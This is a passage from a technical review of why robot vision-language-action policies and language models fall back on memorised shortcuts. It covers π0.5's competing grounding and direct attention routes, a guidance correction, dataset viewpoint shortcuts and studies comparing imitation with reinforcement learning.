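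The swap alone can't show why the arm returns to the old place. The robot had always gone there in that scene, and the named object had always been there, so a policy that relies on the scene and one that relies on the object's name would both return to it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction. They chose five pairs of scene and instruction in which the scene's usual target, the newly named object's training place and that object's current position are all in different places. If the gripper first closes at the scene's usual target, this indicates a *scene shortcut*. If it first closes at the newly named object's training place, this indicates an *instruction shortcut*, which works like the corner rule in the grey-key room.

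The table shows where the gripper first closed. TurboVLA and SmolVLA are VLAs designed to run on modest hardware, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens.

| Model | Runs | Scene's usual target | Named object's training place | Named object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
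| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models relied mostly on the scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly on the instruction shortcut. The instruction clearly affects where the π models go, but they go to a place memorised in training.

The choice of pairs matters because a policy with an instruction shortcut will pass the test if the newly named object is where it was in training. On LIBERO-PRO's version of the test, π0 completed 94% of runs for the alphabet soup and none for the other nine instructions in the Object suite. The soup being in its training position could explain this pattern.

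Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, also changed the named object in LIBERO's Object scenes, but π0.5 headed for the scene's original target in 86.5% of their runs. This looks like a scene shortcut, but the suite has only two training places, so the new object's training place will often be where the scene's usual target sits, and a policy returning to the named object's training place would go there too. Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The failure also occurs outside the simulator. On a real robot, in six scenes, π0.5 headed for the original object in 80.8% of runs and for the newly named one in 10.8%.

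#### A fault in LIBERO-PRO's code

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code that affects the benchmark's published scores. On changed tasks, the code still gave the policy the old instruction but checked for the new goal. With the fault fixed, π0.5 completed about 26% of runs on changed tasks on average, ranging from 11% to 53% across suites. The score of about 1% that Zhou and colleagues published therefore probably understates how well π0.5 follows new instructions. Tang and colleagues' reasoning model would still lead with 57%, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

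The same fault affected the rewording tests, but the correction changes little there, since π0.5 still completed at least 91% of runs in every suite.

#### Vision still adjusts the movement

A policy can use either shortcut without sending the arm to fixed coordinates. In nine runs, Chen and colleagues swapped the named object with another and then shifted the replacement by 10 cm. π0.5 followed the replacement to its shifted position every time. The policy had apparently chosen the wrong target from memory and then used the camera to approach it accurately.

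This kind of adjustment can make a policy look better at finding objects than it is when a test moves them only a short distance. In scenes from LIBERO's Goal suite, π0-FAST reached 80% of the objects that Zhang and colleagues moved by less than 20 cm, but only 3% of those they moved by more than 30 cm.

### Attention from the object's name

The 42 reaches suggest that π0.5 can sometimes locate the moved object. The model divides each camera image into patches and represents every patch, every piece of the instruction and every action as a token. Zhang and colleagues investigated by measuring how the model's attention from the object's name was spread over the patches of the main camera's image.

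When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention on the object's patches averaged 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named the object, and 1.3 times when it named something else, so the objects' appearance alone doesn't explain the attention. In the other four policies they measured, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5 when the instruction named the object.

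All three π models are built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention also follows a moved object. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability before their final training on LIBERO, so the LIBERO demonstrations can't have caused the loss.

In π0.5, attention from the object's name usually falls on the object while the arm goes somewhere else. But attention maps are weak evidence about what controls the arm, because they indicate where information could come from, and a network can collect information that never affects its actions.

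They also vary between objects. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the instruction names the BBQ sauce but π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce, the scene's original target. Zhang and colleagues found that the name "BBQ sauce" doesn't direct π0.5's attention to the right bottle, so the two results are compatible.

Jiang and colleagues also trained probes that identified the named object almost perfectly, even though the policies rarely went to it. The probes read activity at the instruction's own tokens, where the name is part of the input, so their success confirms only that the network keeps the name, not that it locates the object.

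### Cutting the two routes

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the actions by two routes. In the *grounding route*, image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the *direct route*, action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer.

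If the policy never used the object's location, cutting the grounding route wouldn't change the number of reaches. Cutting the direct route would increase that number if the route was pulling the arm back to the training place.

For this test, they didn't count reaches in two of the five tasks, because the swap had put the named object at the other training place, where the arm might find it by following a different memorised movement. That left 29 reaches with no cut. Each row of the table covers 200 runs of π0.5 with moved objects.

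| Route cut | Reaches | Closes at the training place | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because they include all five tasks.

Both predictions for a conflict were correct. Cutting the grounding route eliminated all 29 reaches, so the policy was already using the object's location. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches, and nearly all of them depended on the grounding route, since cutting both routes left only 4.

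In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route. In a repeat of the experiment, it reached the object in 213 of 250 runs without the grounding route. Either route is generally enough when the object is in its usual place, so the demonstrations provided little training signal favouring one over the other.

One model can thus contain usable information about the current scene alongside a memorised response that usually overrides it. π0.5's 119 returns to the old place therefore don't show that it lacked information about where the object was. With its direct route intact, π0 behaves almost identically, but cutting that route produced no reaches to the object, and the gripper still closed at the training place in 198 of 200 runs. π0 doesn't seem to have a hidden ability to reach the object that cutting the route could reveal.

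#### What the direct route carries

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two routes different instructions. In the alphabet soup task, the gripper first closed at the soup's training place in 29 of 50 runs when the action tokens received the soup instruction, but in only 9 when they received another object's instruction or none. In the orange juice task, the gripper went to another object's training place in 16 of 50 runs when the action tokens received that object's instruction. It never went there when they received the juice instruction or none. So the direct route can move the arm towards a place associated with a particular instruction.

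The pull doesn't come only from the tokens of the name. Hiding just those tokens from the action tokens barely changed the number of reaches, from 29 to 30. The rest of the instruction's wording is the same throughout the suite, so its other tokens have presumably picked up information about which object it names.

#### How far to trust the cuts

Cutting connections gives better evidence than an attention map because it changes what the robot does. But the two routes don't fully separate what the robot sees from what it has memorised. Instruction tokens in π0.5 also draw on the image, so the direct route can carry information about the current scene, and image tokens might contribute to the memorised response.

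*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) gives independent evidence of this overlap. In three VLAs, the researchers copied internal activity between runs with the target in different places. In π0.5, both the image tokens and the later layers' text tokens carried the target's location. The researchers copied activity only at the first step of each run, so their results don't show what guides the arm later. Still, the 64 reaches are best understood as the net effect of removing a route that probably carries some useful information as well as the shortcut.

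Chen and colleagues instead intervened throughout the run, replacing the internal state that π0.5's action tokens use with one computed from another task's opening image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also deprived the policy of up-to-date images. This confirms that the internal state influences the choice of target, but the replacement changes both routes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

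### Correcting the movement as the model generates it

Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a correction that needs no further training, called *Pathway-Separated Guidance*. Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 turns random noise into a short run of movements, in its case over ten steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity $v$, the direction and size of the next adjustment. The method computes this prediction three times, once normally and once with each route cut:

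$$v_g = v - v_{\text{grounding cut}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct cut}}$$

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

Here $v_g$ is the effect of the grounding route, $v_d$ is the effect of the direct route and $\tilde v$ is the corrected velocity. The grounding cut is narrower than before, since it only stops the main camera's image tokens from using object names. The researchers set $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct one.

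For example, suppose the moved object is to the right and its training place is to the left. The policy normally predicts a velocity of $-6$, where negative means left. Cutting the grounding route changes this to $-8$, and cutting the direct route instead changes it to $-1$. The grounding effect is then $-6-(-8) = 2$, a pull to the right, and the direct effect is $-6-(-1) = -5$, a pull to the left. The corrected velocity is $-6 + 5 \times 2 + 5 = 9$, so the arm goes right.

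An earlier method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. In the example, if the two effects add up, the total effect is $2 - 5 = -3$, and amplifying it pushes the arm further left. Something like this happened with the alphabet soup, where the method cut π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

The table gives the results for π0.5 with and without Pathway-Separated Guidance.

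| Test | Reaches | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 22.0% → 52.6% | 16.6% → 40.8% |
| Moved objects, Goal suite | 75.8% → 87.0% | 33.2% → 40.8% |
| Moved objects, Spatial suite | 90.0% → 90.0% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Changed task, average of three suites | 44.6% → 50.4% | 29.6% → 34.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus layouts | 94.5% → 93.7% | 85.8% → 82.5% |
| Original LIBERO | not reported | 96.7% → 95.2% |

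The gain in the first row supports the diagnosis, because the correction uses only signals the model already produces, without retraining the network or supplying the object's position. The size of the gain is a little uncertain, since the researchers chose $a$ and $b$ using some of the tasks and starting positions that appear in the results. On runs that used none of those tasks or starting positions, reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and completed tasks from 13.9% to 28.2%.

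#### Where the correction fails

The method can only amplify a signal the policy already has. It raised π0.5's reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but π0.5 still never reached the moved BBQ sauce, because the sauce's name doesn't direct the policy's attention to the right bottle. The method produced 6 reaches in 500 runs when applied to π0.

Distance is another limit. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues moved ten objects from the Object suite to new places:

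| Distance moved | π0.5 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 179 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 16 of 143 | 67 of 143 |
| Over 30 cm | 0 of 246 | 17 of 246 |

A weak signal partly explains why the robot struggles when objects are moved far. In Goal suite scenes with objects moved more than 30 cm, the correction raised the rate at which the robot reached the object from 24% to 50%. When the researchers replaced the grounding effect with a push in the object's true direction, the rate rose to 81%. The robot still completed only 18% of those tasks, so it also had difficulty after reaching the object.

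All these experiments used one simulated arm in variations of LIBERO's scenes, and the researchers cut the routes in only two models. Jiang and colleagues' real-robot trials confirm that π0.5 goes to the wrong object outside simulation, but they don't show that the same two routes compete there.

### Lifting heavier objects

A memorised response might also determine how a robot moves an object after finding it. For instance, a full carton of milk needs a more careful lift than an empty one. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) tested whether VLAs represent an object's mass and whether they lift heavier objects differently.

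Xu trained linear probes on the activations of seven VLAs as they processed images from real-robot recordings. For mass, the probe had to pick the heavier of two objects that were absent from its training data. It was right about 69% of the time on average using the tokens of the object's name, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which object costs more or is more associated with sound were right about 80% of the time. Fragility was about as hard to read as mass, and deformability, friction and size were also generally harder than properties such as material or price.

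Robot training lowered the probes' accuracy for mass by 8 points in the tokens of the object's name and raised it by 8 points in the image tokens, compared with the underlying vision-language models. So learning to handle objects didn't make mass stand out in these networks. GPT-4.1 assigned the mass labels from the objects' names, so the probes measure general knowledge about what such objects weigh, not the weight of a particular carton.

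#### The same lift for a different weight

Xu tested behaviour by having six of the VLAs perform 23 LIBERO tasks with containers at their original mass and with realistic contents added. The milk carton, for example, went from 31.7 g to 308.9 g. For 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction revealed the change, by asking for the "full carton of milk". For the other 10, the instruction stayed the same but the mug or bowl was visibly full.

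Full containers lowered every model's success rate. SmolVLA's fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction gave the cue, but most of that drop came from the wording. At the original mass, calling the carton "empty" or just "carton of milk" lowered the rate nearly as much. The added mass lowered no model's success rate by more than another 8 points.

A policy can succeed with a heavier object without adapting to it, if its usual lift is strong enough. Xu therefore compared the ten movement commands that followed each grasp:

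$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac12\,(\bar d_{OO} + \bar d_{XX})}$$

$R$ is the average difference between a run in the original condition $O$ and a run in the changed condition $X$, divided by the average difference between two runs in the same condition. A value near 1 means the change affected the commands no more than ordinary variation between runs did. The table gives $R$ for vertical movement.

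| Change | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | SmolVLA | VLA-JEPA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded name, same mass | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| "Empty", same mass | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| "Full", heavier | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.38 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Visibly full, heavier | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

Most values are close to 1, so most of the policies lifted the heavier objects much as before.

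SmolVLA lifted containers more slowly in response to unfamiliar wording. It slowed down for "full" containers, as people do with heavy objects, but it slowed by about the same amount for "empty" ones, and nearly as much when the new name didn't mention the contents. Without the last two controls, SmolVLA could easily have looked like an exception that understood weight.

π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lifts only when the contents were visible, and they lifted the heavier objects faster, the opposite of what people do. The extra weight alone doesn't explain this, since both had values near 1 when the containers were heavier but looked the same. The likeliest cause is the changed pixels. Xu didn't test visible contents at the original mass, which would have settled the matter.

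These results are weaker evidence of an overriding memory than the experiments with π0.5's two routes. The probes found only a rough indication of mass, and no intervention showed that the policies could use it. LIBERO also gives every object the same density, and these containers originally weighed at most 68 g, so its demonstrations provided little training signal for lifting heavy objects differently.

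## Changing the demonstrations or the training method

LIBERO's demonstrations did little to teach the policies to adjust a lift to an object's weight, or to look for an object anywhere but its usual place. Besides changing the architecture, as with the attention design that helped on long lists of actions, researchers can collect demonstrations that teach these skills or replace imitation with a method that rewards success.

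### Robot data from separate collections

Many VLAs start from recordings that different laboratories made independently. The largest open pool, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million runs. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its collections that developers have used to train several VLAs. Little varies within a collection, because moving the cameras or changing the room is a lot of work, and most collections cover fewer than ten tasks. The collections also hardly overlap, with only 165 of about 182,000 tasks occurring in more than one.

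The background or camera angle can therefore indicate which collection an image resembles, and so which task is likely. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection. All three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in another collection.

#### How much the viewpoint reveals

Xing and colleagues consider two collections of demonstrations of equal size. Let $u$ be a factor the task depends on, such as the object named in the instruction, and let $v$ be an irrelevant factor, such as the camera viewpoint. They assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each collection, and that the collections share no objects or viewpoints.

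Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and $n$ equally likely options have an entropy of $\log_2 n$. In the pooled data, it takes one bit to specify the collection. The rest of the uncertainty about $u$ is the average of its entropies in the two collections, and the same goes for $v$:

$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}, \qquad H(v) = 1 + \frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2}$$

The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that the viewpoint reveals about the object. The viewpoint identifies the collection, which is worth one bit. It reveals nothing more, since the two are independent within a collection, so $I(u,v)=1$. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives the normalised version:

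$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the collections. The table shows the result for collections with equally common objects and viewpoints.

| In each collection | $C$ | $\bar I$ | Bits the viewpoint reveals about the object | Bits it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 object, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
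| 2 objects, 2 viewpoints | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 objects, 8 viewpoints | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

The normalised score falls even though the viewpoint identifies the collection equally reliably in every row. The last column shows more clearly why variety should help. With one object per collection, the viewpoint determines which object to pick up, so a policy can match every demonstration without using the instruction. With eight, the viewpoint leaves three bits of information about the object undetermined, and the policy has to get them from another source. It could still use the viewpoint to rule out half of the objects.

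Sharing objects between collections weakens the link between object and viewpoint. Suppose each collection has one object of its own and both include a third, which appears in half of each collection's runs. The third object is equally common from both viewpoints, so $I(u,v)$ falls to half a bit and $\bar I$ to 0.4. Xing and colleagues also give a general upper bound for overlapping collections, but it isn't reliable. It is zero whenever two collections contain the same objects and viewpoints, even if $I(u,v)$ is positive because one collection mostly pairs the first object with the first viewpoint and the other mostly pairs the second with the second.

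#### Viewpoints and bowl positions in LIBERO

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues built pairs of small datasets from LIBERO's Spatial suite, leaving only one bowl in each scene. Each dataset in a pair had its own range of camera viewpoints and its own set of bowl positions. The tests then combined the viewpoints from one dataset with the bowl positions from the other. A policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for a place where the bowl had been during training with that viewpoint.

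The experiments used a diffusion policy without language and a small VLA called MiniVLA, both trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned pretrained π0. When each collection covered a narrow range of viewpoints and the two ranges were far apart, all three policies relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together brought success above zero for all three. Adding bowl positions to each collection helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to connect with the positions. The policies first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to complete the task, so the success rate alone would have missed the early improvement.

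More variety can also do harm. MiniVLA's success on the swapped tests fell to zero when the number of viewpoints was raised from two to ten, one for each task. If the original two viewpoints covered five tasks each, the change increased the information a viewpoint gave about the task from one bit to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, enough to identify the task exactly.

Xing and colleagues use a simple linear model to suggest why distance matters. The first training step changes each input's weight in proportion to the input's covariance with the correct answer, so if the two collections' viewpoints lie twice as far apart, the viewpoint's weight initially grows about twice as fast. Images in the Open X-Embodiment collections lie further apart than instructions do, which might explain why policies trained on them rely on the images. A large network may not behave like a linear model, but the LIBERO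 results also suggest that distance matters. Those results don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary datasets, because the researchers chose viewpoints around the point where the policies switched between the two behaviours.

#### Two bags on a real table

Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm. In 20 demonstrations the arm put a tissue bag on a plate, always filmed by the left camera. In another 20 it put a snack bag on the plate, always filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time, so the policy could use either the instruction or the camera angle to determine which one to take.

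The tests swapped the cameras. People watched each run and gave it a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus generated images from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 55% |
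| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |

Adding the third object is the more impressive remedy because the tested combinations were still new to the policy. The demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. The generated images contained those combinations, which made the test easier, though flaws in the images may have reduced accuracy. With ten trials per condition, the gap between 55% and 75% could be due to chance, but the improvement over 20% is probably real.

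Another form of data augmentation swaps the objects in recorded images. For example, a program cuts out a banana, fills in the background and pastes a watermelon in the same spot, so the recorded movement still leads to the right place. In a test that tied each fruit to one camera and one tablecloth setting, swapping objects lowered π0's shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25.

### Rewarding success

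In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers or actions, receives a reward for each attempt, and adjusts to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Where imitation maximises the log-probability of the demonstrator's answer, reinforcement learning maximises the average reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim P_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt or situation from the training set $D$, $y$ is the model's own answer, and $r$ is the reward. The two objectives differ in what they score and in where the answers come from. A simple comparison of the methods changes both, so it can't show which difference matters.

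Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model on demonstrations so that its answers had a usable form. They then continued training with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing for each.

In one task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, but in the test the prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13.

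In the other task, street navigation, the model followed written directions along real routes in New York. During training, it turned by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast". The test prompt required relative directions instead, such as "slightly left". Further tests changed only the visual input, replacing black cards with red ones or New York streets with streets in other cities.

| Test | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more imitation |
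|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets as text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets as images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The scores for relative directions are the share of steps that were correct, and the other scores are the share of whole tasks completed correctly. Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation lowered them all.

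The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is the most striking result because it suggests that imitation destroyed an ability the model already had, but it may overstate the loss. A run ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the example routes begin with a turn, so a model that kept using compass directions could score almost nothing without having lost the ability to follow a route. Single-step scores can also overstate how well the other method works. With images and relative directions, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The result for new cities is based on 18 routes.

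Reinforcement learning also depended on a good starting point. In the card game, it failed without initial imitation training because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. In navigation, it could not fix a model that had trained on imitation for too long and got under 1% of the test steps correct before reinforcement learning began. The model improved more when it had more chances to correct its mistakes. Its score on the new card values rose by about half a point with one attempt per problem and by six points with ten.

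To test whether better data would help, Chu and colleagues trained a model by imitation on card games that included errors and the checker's feedback. Its score on the new card values still fell. They concluded that the memorisation comes from imitation itself. But these examples varied the attempts without varying the card values in the prompt.

### When the instruction never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the unchanging prompt was the problem. If every prompt states that a jack counts as 10, a model can learn the game without reading that line. LIBERO's Object suite has the same problem, because each scene always comes with the same instruction.

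The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The Sokoban demonstrations came from a search program and used the moves up, down, left and right. The tests renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the prompt explained the new names. After training on the demonstrations, both a Qwen and a Llama model solved almost none of these renamed puzzles.

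In a further test, the prompt asked for the new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles, compared with 98% under the original instructions, and Llama solved 90%, compared with 92%. Both models could still solve the puzzles but answered with the old names. Llama did the same in the card game, but Qwen kept some ability to use new card values.

Lin, Sang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to vary the prompts. For Sokoban, they replaced the names of the four moves in each example with random words that the prompt defined, and for the card task, they trained on several sets of card values. The second was to use demonstrations with the reasoning written out before the answer. The table gives Qwen's success rates, and the column for renamed moves averages three tests.

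| Training in Sokoban | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Imitation, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Imitation, worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Imitation, both remedies | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

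Varying the prompts raised success with renamed moves from 0% to 88% without changing the objective. It didn't help with harder puzzles, where the worked reasoning was more useful.

In the card game, varied prompts raised Qwen's success from about 24% to 70% when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, but success stayed at about 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in the test that Chu and colleagues used. That test combines a new instruction with arithmetic on numbers above 10, which the demonstrations never contained. Worked reasoning raised success to 86%, and combining it with varied prompts raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

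This is good evidence that imitation can generalise well, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. The researchers took the worked reasoning from another Qwen model already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and kept only its correct solutions. The reinforcement-learning baseline also looks weak in places, since Llama trained this way solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles. For every method, the table gives results for the version of the model with the best average score on these same tests, which may hide how quickly imitation's scores fall as training continues.

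### The number and source of worked solutions

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve question sets from other areas, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempted solutions per problem, while the usual imitation dataset has one.

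The imitation datasets came from either the larger model Qwen3-14B or the Qwen2.5-7B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They varied in size, and the largest matched the total number of attempts made during reinforcement learning, with about 40,000 correct solutions and 98,000 wrong ones.

| Training | Solutions | Average score outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 33.8 |
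| Reinforcement learning | 8 per problem | 43.8 |
| Imitating Qwen3-14B | about 16,000 | 34.9 |
| Imitating the reinforcement-trained model | about 15,000 | 38.7 |
| Imitating Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| Imitating the reinforcement-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| Imitating a mixture, 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Matching only the number of correct solutions raised imitation's score to slightly below that of reinforcement learning. Adding the wrong solutions raised it to 0.6 points above, perhaps because many of them contain correct steps. That difference is about one standard error, and nobody repeated the training to measure how much scores vary between runs, so the result is better treated as a tie. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5.

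Hou and colleagues checked that extra compute didn't explain the result. With training compute matched, using all the different solutions once gave higher scores than repeating a smaller set.

#### Coverage of solution methods

They propose that larger datasets help by covering more ways of solving problems. A language model labelled the method used in each solution and identified 138 methods, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A few were common, but many were rare, and larger datasets contained more of the rare ones. Models trained on larger datasets also used rare methods more often in the new areas.

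To test whether this link was causal, Hou and colleagues trained a model on solutions that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, it produced 40 correct answers with rare methods, compared with 108 for a model trained on ordinary data. So the demonstrations influence which methods a model uses. But this count isn't the overall score, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from rare methods. The Qwen3-14B dataset also covered more rare methods as it grew, yet the score of the model trained on it rose by less than two points. Coverage alone therefore can't be decisive, and it evidently matters that the solutions come from a model similar to the one being trained.

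Their mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer gives a reason why the two objectives might treat rare solutions differently. Suppose a problem has $K$ correct solutions. Imitation copies how often the demonstrator uses each one. It generalises to situations that need a particular solution if that solution makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but succeeds at most half the time if the share is $1/K$ or less. Reinforcement learning gives every correct solution the same reward, and in this analysis it learns all of them equally well. The analysis assumes that training can use the average reward over every possible answer. In practice, a model earns rewards only for answers it tries, so it could miss rare solutions too.

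#### Scores below guessing

Answer format may also matter here. Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%. The model scored 1.1% after imitating the smaller Qwen3-14B dataset, compared with 45.7% after reinforcement learning. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model often failed to answer in the form the test expected. MMLU-Pro and a close variant account for about 70% of the gap between the two models' averages, so answer format may explain much of the apparent failure to transfer reasoning.

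### Practice for robot policies

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on OpenVLA. A simulated robot had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Training used 16 objects and 16 table appearances, and the positions also varied.

The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program. Adding more demonstrations did not improve it. The other policy first learned from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. It received a small reward for grasping and holding the correct object and a larger one for placing it.

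Reinforcement learning did better even under the training conditions, with 93.8% success against 78.1%, so the last two columns of the table give each policy's score as a share of its own score under those conditions.

| Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, share kept | Reinforcement learning, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appearance** | | | | |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
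| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| **Objects and words** | | | | |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Choice between two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 38% | 62% |
| **Execution** | | | | |
| Positions outside the training area | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
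| New starting pose for the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the run | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

The two policies performed about equally well when appearance changed. Practice didn't expose the policy to new textures, so there is no obvious reason it should have helped.

With new objects, much of reinforcement learning's advantage appeared after the grasp. When the robot had to choose between two new objects, the imitation policy grasped the right one in 66% of runs and the reinforcement-learning policy in 75%. The gap grew from 9 points to 28 by the end of the task. Liu, Gao and colleagues describe the imitation policy repeatedly trying to grasp a new object it was already holding. Reinforcement learning therefore improved handling more clearly than it improved recognition.

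The differences were largest when the starting pose was new or objects moved during the run. The motion planner always started from the same pose and followed efficient paths, so its demonstrations contained few awkward positions and no recovery from a failed grasp. During practice, the robot's arm covered a wider area and reached more orientations, and the policy had to deal with its own mistakes. Random moves gave the Othello networks similar variety.

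Liu, Gao and colleagues did not train an imitation policy on the practising robot's runs, so their experiment cannot show whether the reward mattered or only the wider range of situations. It also covers one simulated task, and a planner's demonstrations may be narrower than a person's.

The imitation policy still did far better with moved objects than the imitation-trained OpenVLA models in LIBERO-PRO, which never succeeded. The two tests use different robots and tasks, but another important difference is that the imitation policy was trained with objects placed all over a rectangular area, so no object's name was associated with a fixed position.

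### What depends on the data and what on the objective

Several of the failures shrink or disappear when the data change and the objective stays the same, so they come from the data. Adding a third object filmed by both cameras stopped π0 from using the camera angle to choose a bag. Training on varied prompts made Qwen use new names for its moves. Training on more solutions from a suitable source let imitation match reinforcement learning outside mathematics.

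The robot policy's ability to recover probably comes from data too, but reinforcement learning generates that data during training. Imitation can use it afterwards, as with the worked solutions, where the best imitation results relied on models that had already practised. The data still has to come from either practice or recorded demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries.

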